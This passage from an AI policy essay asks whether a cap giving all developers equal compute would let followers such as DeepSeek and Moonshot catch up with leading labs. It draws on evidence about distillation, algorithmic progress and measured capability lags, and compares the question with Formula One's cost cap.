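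Tying extra compute to safety would make more sense. Under felipecalerof's plan, a company would get a higher research limit if regulators approved its evidence that it could manage faster progress. This might favour the leaders, which can afford larger safety teams, but it would at least reward something the regulator wanted.

Formula One's rules for customer engines may be a better model than its handicaps. McLaren won two titles under these rules with engines it bought from Mercedes at a capped price. AI regulators could similarly give smaller companies and countries access to approved models without helping them train their own. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reason to join the treaty they propose. Customers would still depend on the leaders and could distill the models, so both price and use would need limits. But the arrangement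 would spread many of AI's benefits without increasing the number of developers able to build the most dangerous systems.

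## Whether AI developers catch up when compute is equal

The closest evidence on how AI developers would compete with equal compute comes from developers, many of them Chinese, that now have far less compute than the leaders. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

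### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up. The developer could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). Each helps only if the developer gains more from it than the leaders do, since otherwise the tenfold gap remains.

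DeepSeek has shown that a company short of compute can invent useful methods. The shortage also gives it a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, while a leader loses more when such an idea fails because its training runs are larger. But inventing methods takes compute too, and the leaders can pay for more experiments and more of the best researchers. OpenAI and Google produced many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch thinks inventing new methods probably favours the leaders.

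AI developers can copy each other's methods quickly. Within seven months, a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Its version scored about 80% on an accuracy measure, compared with 90% for the original, and used around half the compute. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and Epoch has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. But a copier must then train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving meanwhile. Leaders can also copy their followers, most easily when the followers publish their work.

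Distillation seems to help followers most, and it doesn't take much data. About four billion tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to pass on many of DeepSeek-R1's abilities, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on one science test and by a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics test. The savings differ too much between the two tests to be a good guide to general ability. The model being trained also can't be too small. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, and models distilled from it scored 62% with 32 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion and 34% with 1.5 billion.

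Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but less than tenfold. Even combined with the other two routes, it probably does not close a tenfold compute gap. Epoch describes its evidence as limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would change the answer.

### If a cap removed the gap

Epoch's reasoning suggests that the leaders would lose much of their advantage if every developer had the same compute, because a follower could then run as many experiments and train as large a model. Epoch did not test this. The follower would still need equally good researchers, as well as time to learn the leader's newest methods.

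A compute cap can help rivals catch up only if it covers experiments. Most compute spending at AI developers goes to experiments, according to Epoch, and even MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on them than on final training runs. A limit on each training run would not limit that spending. In the earlier example, the leader had 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year for experiments and its rival had 10²⁷. If a proper test of an idea takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the leader can test 90 ideas a year and the rival 10.

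### Whether better methods need more compute

The size of a proper test matters because some methods work better at larger scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-dependent innovations, which help most when a developer has a lot of compute, from compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale. If the important innovations are compute-dependent, a developer with more compute gains more from the same published paper.

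*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* directly compares transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of small sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Later refinements to the transformer gave a modest gain that barely changed with size. The paper then extrapolates to larger models and estimates that all the innovations it considers together increased compute efficiency about 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute, but perhaps only 20-fold for a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP.

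These results come from very small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so estimates for large models extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude. Some earlier studies also found that new designs made little difference to how performance grows with compute.

If the finding holds for large models, it makes equal compute more valuable to followers. A cap would take away both the leader's larger models and the extra benefit it gets from using everyone's methods at larger scale.

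A cap might also slow the discovery of new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that researchers may overlook a method whose benefits appear only at large scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates the compute that went into developing each of 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to have a dramatic effect. But it also finds that the compute behind the more demanding innovations has doubled each year. At that rate, it would rise 16-fold in four years, and a cap that was harmless at first could become restrictive.

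Better data may matter more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one publicly known model design and one public training dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of them. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer model design 3.7-fold. The two together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection might help large models less.

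Any developer could have used these designs and data, so this progress gave no developer a lasting advantage. A leader's advantage comes from what it keeps private, which may include its data.

### How much depends on the developer

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of methods. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they estimated how scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, depended on training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4-fold a year.

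This suggests that a cap on total compute would remove most of the leaders' advantage. But the compute used for the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, a range so large that compute was almost certain to explain most of the differences in results. Among developers with equal compute, methods would determine the ranking.

Those remaining differences could be large. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. But Microsoft was not leading the industry. Developers of smaller models tended to look more efficient, and the estimate counts distillation, or learning from a stronger "teacher" model, as part of a developer's own technique. Some of Microsoft's apparent advantage may come from distillation, which a rival could imitate.

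Efficiency also varied within companies. Among models from the major developers, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after Mertens and colleagues adjusted for developer and release period. Some of this gap must come from specialised models and the choice of test. But a company that knows how to train an efficient model evidently does not do so every time, so with equal compute the ranking of companies might change from one release to the next.

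### How far behind followers are now

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found the best open-weight model available and the last date on which the overall leader had not been clearly better than it. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the one it was catching up with. Epoch thinks this may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models.

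CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models on CAISI's tests, two of which were not public. On one of those two, which involved rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model matched American ones released about two months earlier.

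Later estimates also vary with the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking and computer security, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test on photographs of furniture assembly. The most recent figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

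| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, average since January | 4 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Open-weight models, computer security | 6 to 7 months |
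| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

A follower can also catch up at one task while trailing at another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). That month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the best recent models.

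These lags have at least two causes. Followers have less compute, and they take time to learn new methods. A cap on total compute would remove only the first cause, so the lag should be shorter under a cap than it is today, unless the leaders became more secretive.

Developers with plenty of compute are closer together in capability. In Epoch's data for late April 2026, the best publicly available models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159 on its capabilities index, and Moonshot's best scored 152. OpenAI's flagship models had been gaining about a point a month, so the first four companies were within roughly four months of one another. Their compute was not equal and the scores are uncertain by several points, but this is probably the closest developers have come so far to competing with equal compute.

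### A simple model of the lag

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a cap gives every developer the same compute, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. If followers use methods that are L years out of date, the leader's edge is

edge = gᴸ

With g = 3 and L = 0.5, the edge is about 1.7, so the leader's model performs as if it had 1.7 times the follower's training compute. If the leader also had ten times the compute, its total advantage would be about 17. A cap that made compute equal would therefore reduce the advantage from about 17 to about 1.7.

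If secrecy doubled the lag to a year, the edge would rise to 3. If progress slowed to g = 1.5 and the lag stayed at six months, the edge would fall to about 1.2, because six months would bring less progress. With a one-year lag and g = 1.5, the edge would be 1.5.

The answer depends heavily on g, and estimates of it vary widely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which gives a g of roughly 3. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6 for modern models. Epoch's more recent best guess, which includes the training that follows pre-training, is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

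| Estimate of g | Source | Edge with a 6-month lag | Edge with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small models and public methods | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2.1 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 2.8 | Epoch AI, halving every eight months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 3.4 | Calculated from Mertens and colleagues | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | *From AGI to ASI* | 2.4 | 6 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, recent best guess | 3.2 | 10 |

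If g is 10, a one-year lag in methods sets followers back as much as the tenfold compute gap they probably can't close today, so secrecy could cancel most of the benefit they get from the cap. If g is nearer 2, a one-year lag gives the leader only about twice the followers' effective compute.

One real case suggests that followers benefit from more than the steady spread of methods. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. Six months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7 with g = 3, or 3.2 with g = 10. Some of the remaining difference may come from distillation, tuning for public tests, or an error in the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative.

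The model also leaves out any discoveries followers make themselves. Suppose everyone shares methods more than six months old, and each developer's newer, private discoveries multiply its efficiency by 3 a year for the leader and by 2 a year for the follower. The leader's edge is then (3 ÷ 2)^0.5, or about 1.2. A cap on total compute would give both the same number of experiments and should bring their rates of improvement closer, while a limit on each run would leave the leader discovering faster.

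The lag could grow for other reasons. Leaders might hold back their best models, and proprietary data or AI systems that automate research could give them advantages that are harder to copy. Leaders are already trying to restrict distillation. According to Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a way to coordinate against it, and both houses of Congress are advancing legislation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the practice as one way Chinese developers make up for a growing shortage of compute. With equal compute, they would need it less.

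### How this compares with racing

In Formula One, rivals narrowed the gap when they had access to the leader's technology or staff. Racing Point copied the leader's car, McLaren bought its engines and Red Bull hired its engineers. AI developers learn from one another in similar ways.

Honda took seven seasons to catch up, while AI developers reproduced reasoning models within months, even though OpenAI had disclosed little about how its own worked. A developer can test an idea on a small model and train a full-sized one in about three months, whereas an engine maker has to design, build and wear out physical parts. Racing therefore probably overstates how long a lead in methods would last under an equal cap.

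Followers' chances also look worse in racing than in AI. The gaps between teams narrowed under the cost cap, but the same four teams stayed in front. Moonshot and DeepSeek, with far less compute than the leading AI developers, have come closer to them than any team at the back of the grid had come to the top teams on a tenth of their budget. Followers this close could plausibly join the leading group if a cap on total compute were low enough to remove their main disadvantage.

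Renault's engines offer the lesson that rivals stay behind when the rules stop them from correcting a mistake. The AI evidence cannot confirm this, because every AI lag measured so far comes from a period when followers could train a new model whenever they had the money. A halt to training would stop followers from doing so, even if they had learned the leader's methods.
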